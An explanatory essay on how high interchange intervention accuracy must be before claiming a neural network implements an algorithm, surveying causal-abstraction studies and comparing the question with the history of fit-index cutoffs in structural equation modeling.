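# How high must intervention accuracy be before claiming a network implements an algorithm?

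## What intervention accuracy measures and what the claim adds

A neural network computes its output through layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Anyone with the trained weights can follow every step and still not know how the network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for a more usable description, often an algorithm with a few named steps. To test such a description, researchers usually run the network on one input, overwrite part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and check whether the output is the one the algorithm predicts. Intervention accuracy, which papers call interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of these experiments that come out as predicted. The definition of IIA includes no threshold for claiming that the network implements the algorithm, so a researcher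 who measures 0.93 still has to decide whether that is enough.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) laid out the procedure that most later work follows. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, looks for places in the network that might hold the algorithm's intermediate results, and tests those places by swapping their contents between inputs.

### One swap, step by step

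An algorithm, in this literature, is a causal model: a set of variables, with a rule for each that computes its value from other variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) represents it as a graph without loops that computes a function from inputs to outputs. The standard small example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the question is whether the first two stand in the same relation as the last two. The answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables and one output:

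$$Y_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad Y_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2]$$

A network can solve this task perfectly without working that way. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists two other algorithms that never make a mistake on it. One computes only $Y_1$ before the final step, and the other stores only the identity of $x_1$. All three algorithms give the same output on every input, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart. Their intermediate values differ, so they respond differently when someone changes one of those values midway.

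To change a value inside the network, the researcher needs an alignment, which matches each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network's internal state. The alignment also includes a function that translates the numbers in that part into values of the variable. The match for inputs and outputs follows from how people built and trained the network, but the researcher has to guess the match for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Suppose the researcher guesses that, in a layer of eight neurons, the first four carry $Y_1$ and the last four carry $Y_2$.

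An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source. It keeps the base input, replaces $Y_1$ with the value it has on the source, and recomputes whatever depends on $Y_1$. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses triangles, squares and pentagons as the objects, and two of its inputs make a good example.

| Run of the algorithm | Objects | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | Output |
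|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base, with $Y_1$ from the source | as in the base | False | False | True |

So the algorithm predicts True. To test the network, the researcher runs it on the source input and copies the activations of the first four neurons. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, overwrites the same four neurons with the copied values, and lets the later layers finish. The network has one output number for True and one for False. If the number for True is larger, the swap counts as a match.

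This pair is a demanding test because neither original run outputs True. A network would output False if it ignored the swap, or if the swap carried over the source's whole answer instead of only the fact about $x_1$ and $x_2$. Many pairs are less demanding, because the algorithm predicts no change in output whenever the base and source have the same value of $Y_1$.

The definition of a match depends on the task. For a language model, *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) counts a match when the model's highest-scoring next token is the one the algorithm gives. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats a single match as "a piece of evidence in favor of the hypothesis", which is about the right weight to give it.

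### From one swap to a score

Write $N_{Y \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's output on base $b$ when the part aligned with variable $Y$ takes its value from source $s$, and $A_{Y \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the algorithm's output under the corresponding swap. Over $n$ pairs of inputs, intervention accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{Y \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = A_{Y \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\,\big]$$

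where the bracket contributes 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. This is a sample mean. It estimates an expected value over the intervention distribution, the rule by which the researcher draws the inputs and the swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, insists on stating that rule, because a different rule gives a different quantity. If each variable of the algorithm has a 10% chance of being part of a swap, the score describes agreement under mild disturbance. At 50% the disturbance is much more severe, and the same network with the same alignment may score differently without anyone having made an error.

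Intervention accuracy depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If the source and base are the same input, the swap leaves the network's values unchanged, so the network gives its ordinary output. The algorithm also gives its ordinary output, which is the correct answer. Intervention accuracy on such pairs is therefore just task accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, and a network that has mastered the task scores 1.00 whatever goes on inside it. In general, though, a network can have perfect task accuracy and imperfect intervention accuracy because it has found a good solution other than the hypothesized one, according to a tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab.

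Papers also differ in how they compute intervention accuracy when an algorithm has several variables. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, define the score for one variable at a time. Chang and colleagues report the average over variables. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) counts a pair of inputs only if the swap matches for every variable in the algorithm. If two variables each match on 95% of pairs, the average is 0.95, but the stricter score can be anywhere from 0.90, if the failures fall on different pairs, to 0.95, if they fall on the same pairs. Comparing two papers to the second decimal therefore requires checking which score each one computed.

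### Exact and approximate abstraction

"The network implements the algorithm" has a precise meaning in the theory, and it is stricter than any score. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, under a given alignment, if

$$\tau\big(N_{I}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $I$ that the alignment covers. Here $\tau$ is the translation from the network's numbers into the algorithm's values. In words: intervening on the network and then translating the result must agree with translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. A single disagreement refutes the relation.

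When a task is small enough, researchers can check every case. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for a swap of $Y_1$, as many for $Y_2$, and 531,441 when the two variables take their values from two separate sources. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues verified the relation in code for a network whose weights they had set by hand to satisfy it. Chang and colleagues' version of the task has 100 objects instead of three, which gives 100 million inputs and ten thousand trillion pairs. Nobody runs that many, so researchers test a sample of the pairs.

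Networks trained on realistic tasks seldom agree perfectly with the algorithm, so the theory has a graded version. To apply it, researchers choose a measure of how similar two outcomes are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the similarities as one number. If that number exceeds a cutoff η, the algorithm is an η-approximate abstraction of the network. Intervention accuracy is the average similarity when similarity is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise.

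A score of 0.93 therefore means that the network and the algorithm agreed on 93% of the tested interventions, but it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. They might be spread over all kinds of input, or the network might fail every time on one kind that makes up 7% of the sample. Interpretability papers mostly report this average, but an earlier proposal by Sander Beckers and colleagues used the largest distance over all interventions. By that measure, a network with a single mismatch scores as badly as one that fails on every intervention. Someone worried about rare failures might prefer that measure.

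### Learning the alignment

The swap in the worked example moved whole neurons. Networks often spread a variable across many neurons that also carry other information, and then swapping whole neurons goes wrong even though the variable is there to be found. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a network that one can work through by hand. It takes two inputs $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and computes whether both are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

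$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q,$$

and outputs True when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The hidden values are just $p$ and $q$ turned through 20 degrees, and the network is right on all four inputs.

Suppose we align $h_1$ with $p$ and $h_2$ with $q$, then replace $p$ in the base $p=0, q=1$ with its value from the source $p=1, q=1$. The algorithm now has two ones and gives True. The network has $h_1 = 0.60$ from the source and $h_2 = 0.94$ from the base, which add up to 1.54, so it gives False. This mismatch rules out exact abstraction under this alignment. But the other fifteen of the sixteen possible pairs of base and source match, so intervention accuracy is 15/16, or 0.94 (a swap with no effect would have scored 0.75). If we instead rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees before the swap and forward again after it, the rotated coordinates are exactly $p$ and $q$,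 and all sixteen pairs match. The two tests differ only in the alignment, and the wrong alignment would still have passed a cutoff of 0.90.

Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds the rotation by training. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. Each training example consists of a base, a source and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap. Gradient descent, the same procedure of small corrections that trains networks, adjusts a rotation so that the network's output after the swap agrees with the algorithm's as often as possible. If $R$ holds the $k$ directions that the search assigns to a variable, the swap replaces the base's hidden state $h(b)$ with

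$$h(b) + R R^{\top}\big(h(s) - h(b)\big),$$

which takes those $k$ coordinates from the source and leaves everything at right angles to them alone. The researcher chooses $k$ and the layer, usually by trying several. A learned function of this kind, which picks out the part of the state matched to a variable, is an alignment map.

Training raises the score on the pairs it uses, so the reported score should come from pairs held out of training. Chang and colleagues use one set of pairs to fit the alignment, a second to choose settings such as the layer, and a third for the final measurement. Geiger, Wu and colleagues generated 640,000 training pairs and 19,200 test pairs for hierarchical equality, but the caption of their results table describes the scores as accuracies on training data. The difference between training and test accuracy is probably slight with so many pairs and such a small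 rotation, but it could be larger for a large model and a few hundred prompts. Held-out pairs do not help if the alignment map is flexible enough to produce matches by itself, which is the problem that the title of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* refers to.

### From the score to the claim

The claim that a network computes whether $x_1$ equals $x_2$, and then uses the result, describes how the network works and is meant to hold even for inputs that nobody sampled. The evidence is an average of matches, which falls short of that claim in several ways. Sampling error is the easiest to deal with. With 1,000 independently drawn pairs, a standard bound that Asiaee uses puts the true value within about 0.043 of the measured one at 95% confidence, so a score of 0.93 is consistent with a true value from about 0.89 to 0.97. More pairs will narrow that range but won't fix the other shortfalls.

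A match compares only outputs, whereas the exact relation also requires the intermediate variables to agree. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the score for an algorithm as "oblivious to its variables, its mechanisms, or its causal graph". Two algorithms that give the same outputs under the tested swaps therefore get the same score, however different they are inside.

The swaps also test only internal states that some real input produces. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, therefore treat agreement under interchange interventions as a weaker relation than agreement under arbitrary settings of the internal state. Geiger, Lu and colleagues had taken agreement on all pairs of inputs as proof of the full relation. The two positions are closer than they sound, because in the later theory from Geiger and Lu's group, the alignment does not translate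 states that no input produces, so there is nothing further to test. Leaving those states out is reasonable if the claim is about the network in normal use, but less reasonable if the claim is meant to predict what happens when someone edits the network's activations directly.

A hypothesis can score higher while making a weaker claim. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers, and scored several algorithms at each of its twelve layers. The algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, which was almost guaranteed because that variable is the answer itself. Algorithms that first add two of the numbers specify an order for the computation, and in the middle layers they matched only part of the time. A cutoff applied to the score alone would therefore favour algorithms that specify very little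 about how the network computes its answer.

The sources differ somewhat on how to interpret intervention accuracy. *MIB* describes it as the degree to which the algorithm faithfully abstracts the network. Chang and colleagues more cautiously say that a high score supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but "does not by itself establish" an exact abstraction. Their reading is safer because "degree" is accurate only relative to a chosen distribution of interventions and a chosen statistic, and most people who hear that a network implements an algorithm to degree 0.93 will not have either in mind.

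The theory also doesn't specify how close an approximation has to be. The definition of approximate abstraction gives no value for η, and, as Pîslar and colleagues remark, the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate either. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave these choices open on purpose. They write that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation, and that for safety reasons some kinds of input may call for a perfectly faithful account of the network, while for others it matters less. Whoever makes the claim has to choose the cutoff and defend it.

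## What scores researchers have accepted as enough

Researchers have claimed that a network implements an algorithm when intervention accuracy was 1.00, and also when it was 0.86. They mostly compared a score with others from the same study, such as those for rival algorithms or random alignments, and seldom with a cutoff. Explicit rules for how high a score must be are recent and conflict with one another.

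### From subsets to averages

Geiger and colleagues, who laid out the swapping procedure in a 2021 paper, studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of quantifiers and negations. A fine-tuned version of BERT, an early language model, got 88% of the test right, and a simpler recurrent network got 46%. They hypothesized that BERT works out the logical relation between matching phrases, such as the two object noun phrases, and uses it to reach its answer. They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs, and based their claim on the largest set of examples they could find within which no swap failed, rather than on an average.

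These sets covered "a significant number of examples" for BERT and were much smaller for the recurrent network. The paper concludes that BERT "partially realizes" the algorithm, but only on the examples in the set. It gives no minimum size for the set. The method was brittle because one failed swap is enough to exclude an example, and Pîslar and colleagues later called it too rigid.

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to respond to swaps as a chosen algorithm would. In one task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Their best version of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, matched the algorithm on 96.64% of test swaps, and they called the algorithm a "near perfect abstraction" of it. With ordinary training, the same classifier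 scored 88.80% on its training data, which they called "quite high", and 20.60% on test images, which they called "total failure". The test images put digits in positions that the training data had left out.

The paper also includes a small example network that computes whether two inputs are both true. It fails 6 of 32 swaps, for a score of 81.25%, and the paper states that the algorithm is not an abstraction of it. A score of 96.64% would also fail this strict standard. For imperfect scores, the paper proposes a sliding scale on which a higher score gives a researcher more "license" to reason about the algorithm in place of the network. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how high a score must be before a researcher can claim that the network implements the algorithm.

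### Two perfect scores with different conclusions

Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation, reached perfect scores on networks trained without swaps. In the 2023 paper that introduced it, Geiger and colleagues reached 1.00 on hierarchical equality with a small network, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons and 0.73 for the whole-neuron alignment closest to the learned one. They concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". The 1.00 is the best of three runs at the most favourable setting. Other settings at the same layer gave between 0.88 and 0.99.

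Their second task used BERT again, to decide whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by one word. The algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". This algorithm also scored 1.00. But the researchers found that they could split the part of the network matched to the entailment variable into two pieces, one for each word's identity. On 97% to 98% of pairs, swapping only the first word's piece gave the same result as in an algorithm that stores that word. They therefore interpreted the part as a "data structure" holding two words rather than a judgment about entailment. The same check on hierarchical equality gave about 0.50, so they kept the stronger claim for that task.

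The score was 1.00 both times, so the researchers could not have used it to choose between the two interpretations. Baselines also need checking, because the brute-force scores printed for the BERT task are identical to those for hierarchical equality in all nine columns, which looks like a copying error.

### The Alpaca study

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a much larger network that they had not trained for the task. Alpaca is a language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. They asked it to answer yes if an amount of money lay between two given prices and no otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time.

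The researchers tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly. One that checks whether the amount is above the lower price and leaves the rest to the final step scored 0.90. Another that checks both prices separately scored 0.86. A third that works from the midpoint of the price range scored 0.70, and a fourth that stores the whole range as a single value scored 0.72. When a random rotation replaced the learned one, the first two algorithms scored about 0.50 and the last two about 0.60. Each score with the learned rotation is the highest across all the layers and word positions tested, from the best of three runs.

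Wu and colleagues called the first two "highly accurate hypotheses" and the other two inaccurate. In the abstract they write that Alpaca solves the problem "by implementing a causal model with two interpretable boolean variables", which is the algorithm that scored 0.86 and would have failed a fixed cutoff of 0.90. They accepted this score because it is at least as high as Alpaca's own accuracy on the task, and a network that often answers wrongly can rarely match an algorithm that never does. If we put the random-rotation score at 0 and task accuracy at 1, the two-price algorithm scores about 1.03 and the stored-range algorithm about 0.48, so the verdicts look reasonable on that scale.

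The researchers also tested the two-price algorithm on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca had answered wrongly, and it scored 0.71. They took this as a sign that Alpaca was using the same mechanism on those inputs, because its task accuracy there was zero by construction and the pattern of scores across layers and positions resembled the main result. Elsewhere in the paper, they treated scores of 0.70 and 0.72 as grounds for rejecting an algorithm. Both readings are defensible, but the score alone is not enough to tell which one applies.

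Tests under changed conditions are probably better evidence for the claim. The learned alignment for the lower-price check still scored 0.95 on a new price range, and the one for the two-price algorithm scored 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text or changed the answer words. An untrained network of the same design scored as high as 0.69 on the original test but zero on all of these tests.

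### Scores since 2025

Pîslar and colleagues asked whether an analysis is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether the algorithm could be "a completely misleading explanation". They reported results at four cutoffs (1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80) rather than choosing one, measuring how many inputs an algorithm could cover while its score stayed at each level. They wanted to know whether combinations of algorithms describe GPT-2 small better than single ones do. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs and a required score of 1.00, one set of single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs and a combination covered 75%. At 0.80, every algorithm and every combination covered all 64, so the reported advantage of combinations depends on the cutoff.

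Researchers use the MIB benchmark, which supplies tasks and candidate variables, to compare methods for locating those variables in a network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports MIB scores next to a random baseline. For Google's Gemma 2 2B answering multiple-choice questions, distributed alignment search locates the variable for the correct option's position with 93% accuracy at the best layer and 77% averaged over layers. A random part of the network's state, equal in size, gets 33%. For the carry in two-digit addition, the same method gets 35% at the best layer, against 26% for a random part. (The arithmetic scores differ between versions of the MIB paper.) *Programmable Semantic Interventions* also proposes a new method, which scores between 46% and 100% at its best layers across the tasks in the same table, and says in its discussion that the method can "successfully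 identify" the relevant part of the network.

In a comparison of methods, 46% is a success if the older method got 35%, but it would be weak evidence that Gemma implements carrying. The paper warns that intervention accuracy by itself doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right variable. In its table, for example, swapping the entire hidden state at the best layer scores 100% for the answer to a multiple-choice question, which shows only that the answer is somewhere in that layer.

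| Study | Network and task | Score | Comparison | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, 2021 | BERT, sentence inference | largest subset with no failed swap | recurrent network, much smaller subsets | "partially realizes" |
| Geiger and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet18, digit grid | 0.97 | 0.21 with ordinary training | "near perfect abstraction" |
| Geiger and colleagues, 2023 | small network, hierarchical equality | 1.00 | 0.60 and 0.73 for whole-neuron alignments | "truly implements" |
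| Geiger and colleagues, 2023 | BERT, one-word entailment | 1.00 | 0.51 for whole-neuron alignment | a "data structure" of two words |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Alpaca, two price checks | 0.86 | about 0.50 with random rotation | "implementing" |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Alpaca, stored price range | 0.72 | about 0.60 with random rotation | "inaccurate" |
| *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, 2026 | Gemma 2 2B, carry in addition | 0.46 | 0.26 for a random part | "successfully identify" (all tasks together) |

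Researchers did not consistently make similar claims for similar scores. They used the verb "implement" for scores of 1.00 and 0.86, but the more guarded "near perfect abstraction" for 0.97. Some of this variation is reasonable. A score of 0.86 is more impressive in a large general-purpose model than in a small network trained on one task, and Alpaca's errors limited how high the score could go. But because the verb is the same, a reader who sees only the abstract will miss the difference in scores.

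### Rules that disagree

The most explicit numerical rules are on Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets criteria for claims about how parts of a network function. According to the table on its page *A02 — Counterfactual DAS / Interchange Intervention Accuracy*, a score above 0.9 across pairs of variables means that the circuit (the part of the network under study) "faithfully implements the causal variable".

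Another page, *Criterion M3 — Baseline Separation*, instead requires a score at least 0.10 above the higher of two baselines, one from random vectors and one from an untrained network. The score must also be stable across different sets of prompts. A paper that reports only the absolute score fails "unconditionally". The page's example is a score of 0.48 for one component of GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the choice between "is" and "are". The page calls this score competitive because published scores for a related method range from 0.40 to 0.60, and says it would become a finding if the baselines were, for instance, 0.31 and 0.22.

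The two rules can easily contradict each other. If a network scores 0.93 and the higher baseline is 0.88, the network faithfully implements the variable under the first rule, but the result doesn't count under the second because the margin is only 0.05. With a score of 0.48 and a baseline of 0.31, the verdicts are reversed. In the Alpaca study, the two-price algorithm scored 0.86. If we take the untrained network's best score of 0.69 as the higher baseline, the margin is 0.17, which passes the second rule but falls short of the first. The second rule is also impossible to satisfy when a baseline is above 0.90, since no score can exceed 1.00.

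The 0.9 rule fits badly with two other statements on the site. Its *Layers Overview* says that a high absolute score does not establish baseline separation, and its home page says that no single high score validates a claim. The site doesn't draw this distinction, but one could treat the 0.9 rule and the margin over the baselines as answers to different questions. A margin is evidence that the alignment has found something, while a score above 0.9 suggests that the algorithm accounts for nearly all of the tested behaviour.

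The numbers in these rules, 0.9 and 0.10, are one anonymous project's suggestions, and citing "above 0.9" as an accepted threshold would overstate its authority. The pages that contain the rules give no author or institution and no derivation for either number, and one page misdates the Alpaca study by a year. The site's reporting template, *E — How to Report a Baseline*, lists both baselines for the site's own 0.48 result as "NOT YET COMPUTED", so the 0.31 and 0.22 are only illustrations and the result does not yet meet the site's own standard. The demand for baselines is well argued, and anyone can check the reasoning.

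### Setting the threshold before the test

A third page on the site, *Construct Validity*, asks researchers to name a measure, a threshold and a dataset before collecting evidence, so that everyone knows what result would count against their claim. According to the page, no published circuit paper is known to have done this. In one of its examples, the claim fails if intervention accuracy is below 0.10 on held-out data. Almost no hypothesis could fail that test on a yes-or-no task like Alpaca's, where random rotations score about 0.50. Setting a threshold in advance is useful only if a wrong hypothesis would probably miss it.

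*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) describes a procedure for committing in advance, called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers the criterion for success before generating any test data, and tests the prediction on networks not used to develop it. The researcher then intervenes on the mechanism at different strengths, with controls. Finally, the researcher freezes every setting and checks whether the claim still holds under new conditions.

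Bugaud applied a registered test to small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In a sample of 300 new networks, the test identified those with the predicted property with 97.8% precision and 92.0% recall. Editing the weights that carried the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 cases. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds, which is good evidence that the procedure can reject hypotheses.

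These results concern a property shared by many networks, and the measures are precision, recall and counts of broken networks. A researcher with one language model and one intervention accuracy can also register a threshold, but would need another way to choose the number and could still choose one that is easy to meet.

### The case for a common number

That gap is one of the better arguments for a shared cutoff. Registration prevents researchers from lowering their cutoff after they have seen the score, but they can still set it low beforehand. A cutoff that the whole field uses prevents both. Even honest researchers are tempted to accept a low score, because they choose the layer, the position, the size of the aligned part and the number of runs, and someone who has spent months on a hypothesis and gets 0.86 can usually find a good reason why 0.86 is enough. Wu and colleagues had a good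 reason, but readers would find it easier to trust such reasons if authors had to present them as exceptions to a known standard.

A common number would also make results easier to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly correct, but differences in method had made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues argue that without a standard way to audit experiments, builders of medical and other safety-critical systems cannot certify interpretability findings and so make little use of them. Agreeing on a cutoff would force researchers to agree on what they are measuring, although their methods could still differ.

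A published standard would also help reviewers. The reviewers of the Alpaca study asked whether intervention accuracy was well calibrated, and the authors responded with the random-rotation and untrained-network results, which are among the most useful in the paper. With a standard, less experienced reviewers could ask for the same things, and authors would know in advance what to provide.

A cutoff can be useful even though any particular number would be arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary within a range, but they work better than asking each driver to justify a speed. A cutoff of 0.90 would sometimes reject a good hypothesis, but researchers could still publish the score and make a weaker claim.

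The more serious problem is that the same score means different things on different tasks. Random baselines in the studies above run from 0.26 for the carry in addition to about 0.60 for the stored price range. A score of 0.90 is 86% of the way from baseline to perfect in the first case and 75% in the second. A network with 85% task accuracy will seldom reach 0.90, however well the algorithm describes it. A common standard could set a threshold for the margin over the baseline, or for the rescaled score, instead of the raw score. That would be fairer, but it would still apply a single number to studies with very different designs. Researchers already have long experience with such numbers in structural equation modeling, a family of statistical methods for testing hypothesised structures against data.

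## How structural equation modeling got its fixed cutoffs

Structural equation modeling (SEM) is usually used to test hypotheses about hidden causes against correlations among things people can measure. Psychologists often use it to check whether a questionnaire measures the traits its designers intended. The standard test required exact agreement between hypothesis and data, and in large samples almost no hypothesis passed. Researchers turned to graded scores instead, and then had to decide how good a score must be, as users of intervention accuracy must now. The best-known cutoffs came from a 1999 simulation study.

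### Two traits and six items

Suppose a questionnaire has six items. Its designers believe that the first three measure anxiety, $A$, and the last three measure irritability, $B$. Each answer depends on one trait plus some noise that belongs to that item alone:

$$x_i = \lambda_i A + e_i \;\;(i = 1,2,3), \qquad x_i = \lambda_i B + e_i \;\;(i = 4,5,6)$$

The number $\lambda_i$, called a loading, gives the strength of the link between item and trait. The two traits may correlate, by an amount $\varphi$. Nobody can observe $A$ or $B$, but the model determines how the items correlate. If we scale every variable to a variance of 1, two items for the same trait must correlate by $\lambda_i\lambda_j$, and two items for different traits by $\lambda_i\,\varphi\,\lambda_j$. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for each trait and $\varphi = 0.5$, items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, and items 1 and 4 at 0.32.

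Six items have 15 correlations, and the model has to reproduce all 15 from seven numbers (six loadings and $\varphi$). The difference, eight, is the model's degrees of freedom, which count the ways the data could fail to fit the model. In the example, items 3 and 6 should correlate at 0.18. If both ask about sleep, they will probably correlate more strongly than that, and then no choice of the seven numbers will reproduce all the correlations.

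This is a confirmatory factor model, the simplest common kind of structural equation model. For any number of items and traits, Zheng and Bentler (2023), in *Enhancing Model Fit Evaluation in SEM*, write the covariances that the model implies as

$$\Sigma = \Lambda \Phi \Lambda' + \Psi,$$

where $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, $\Phi$ the covariances among the traits and $\Psi$ the noise. Software searches for the values that bring $\Sigma$ as close as possible to $S$, the covariances in the sample. The usual measure of distance, for $p$ items, is

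$$F = \log|\Sigma| - \log|S| + \mathrm{tr}(S\Sigma^{-1}) - p,$$

which is zero when the two matrices are identical.

### The chi-square test and the number of people

The test of exact fit multiplies $F$, the smallest distance the software can find, by the number of people minus one, giving $T = (n-1)F$. If the model is exactly right, the data are normally distributed and the sample is large, $T$ follows a chi-square distribution whose average equals the degrees of freedom. A value much larger than that average is evidence against the model. The null hypothesis is that the model is right, so a researcher who believes in the model hopes for a p-value above 0.05.

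Take a bigger model with 40 degrees of freedom, and suppose 300 people give a chi-square of 60. The p-value is about 0.02, so the test rejects the model. Now suppose that the excess of 20 over the degrees of freedom reflects a real but small flaw in the model. The expected excess grows in proportion to $n-1$, so the same flaw gives very different results in other samples:

| People | Expected chi-square | p-value at that chi-square | RMSEA |
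|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 0.22 | 0.041 |
| 300 | 60 | 0.02 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 107 | below 0.000001 | 0.041 |

The fit index in the last column does not change with sample size in this way. The p-value depends on both the size of the model's flaw and the amount of data, so a researcher who wants to keep a model benefits from recruiting fewer people. According to the psychologist David Kenny, the chi-square test is a reasonable measure of fit with about 75 to 200 cases but is almost always significant with 400 or more.

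A test of exact causal abstraction would have the same problem. A network that differs from the algorithm on one swap in 1,000 has a 90% chance of matching it on all of 100 random swaps, but practically no chance of matching it on all of 10,000.

Bentler and Bonett (1980), in *Significance tests and goodness of fit in the analysis of covariance structures*, argued that the chi-square comparison was not enough to evaluate a model and that researchers should supplement it with fit indices. Zheng and Bentler point out that small samples and non-normal data can also lead the test to reject a correct model. They still want researchers to report it alongside the indices because, with suitable corrections, it can expose errors the indices miss.

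### What the three common indices compare

RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, starts from the excess of chi-square over its degrees of freedom. Dividing that excess by $n-1$ removes most of the dependence on sample size. Two problems remain, as TIBCO's *Noncentrality-Based Indices of Fit* explains: the result is on a squared scale, and it makes no allowance for complex models, which fit better simply because they have more free parameters. So RMSEA also divides by the degrees of freedom and takes the square root:

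$$\mathrm{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\, 0)}{df\,(n-1)}}$$

For the example with 300 people, RMSEA is $\sqrt{20/(40 \times 299)}$, or 0.041. It compares the model with perfect fit, so zero is the best possible value.

CFI, the comparative fit index, compares the model with a null model in which none of the items are related:

$$\mathrm{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\max(\chi^2_{\text{model}} - df_{\text{model}},\, 0)}{\max(\chi^2_{\text{null}} - df_{\text{null}},\, 0)}$$

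A CFI of 0.95 means that the model's misfit is 95% smaller than the null model's. Bentler (1990) proposed CFI in *Comparative fit indexes in structural models*, partly because an earlier index often understated fit in small samples. CFI has the same form as an intervention accuracy rescaled against its baseline.

SRMR, the standardized root mean square residual, skips chi-square and looks directly at the gaps between observed and implied correlations. Revelle (2017), in *Psychology 454*, a set of lecture slides, gives a formula equivalent to

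$$\mathrm{SRMR} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sum_{i \le j}(s_{ij} - \sigma_{ij})^2}{p(p+1)}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the observed correlation between items $i$ and $j$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ the implied one. It is roughly the typical size of a gap. In the six-item example, SRMR is 0.042 if the model misses all 15 correlations by 0.05. It is 0.041 if the model misses one correlation by 0.19 and gets the rest exactly right.

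*Reference-State Bootstrap Correction and Kernel Characterization of Residual-Based Fit Indices* (2026) shows how the indices behave together by fitting three models to a classic dataset, the scores of 301 schoolchildren on nine mental tests.

| Model | Chi-square | df | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 312.26 | 27 | 0.677 | 0.187 | 0.143 |
| Two abilities | 151.47 | 26 | 0.858 | 0.127 | 0.088 |
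| Three abilities (visual, verbal, speed) | 85.31 | 24 | 0.931 | 0.092 | 0.065 |

All the measures rank the models in the same order. The chi-square test rejects all three models, with p far below 0.001. Whether the three-ability model fits well enough to accept depends on the cutoff, and for a long time researchers based their cutoffs on experience.

### Rules of thumb before 1999

The most popular rule was that a fit index above 0.90 showed good fit, and researchers usually cited Bentler and Bonett for it. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) checked the original paper in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*. Bentler and Bonett had written that researchers would need experience to learn which values were meaningful, and that in their own experience, models with indices below 0.90 "can usually be improved substantially". That is a reason to keep working on a model that scores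 0.85, but it doesn't show that a model scoring 0.92 fits well.

Lance and colleagues then looked at 11 organizational research journals from 2000 to 2004 and found 72 articles that cited the 1980 paper, 32 of them in connection with the 0.90 cutoff. Of those 32, 22 credited Bentler and Bonett with the rule that values above 0.90 show good fit, and only two reported their remark correctly. Many researchers also cited the paper for a CFI cutoff, although Bentler did not publish CFI until 1990. The remark's meaning had begun to change by 1987, and Bentler himself wrote in 1992 that excellent models had values "above .90 or so" on the index from the 1980 paper.

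The 0.9 rule for intervention accuracy on the Mechanistic Validity website could easily gain authority through repeated citation in the same way.

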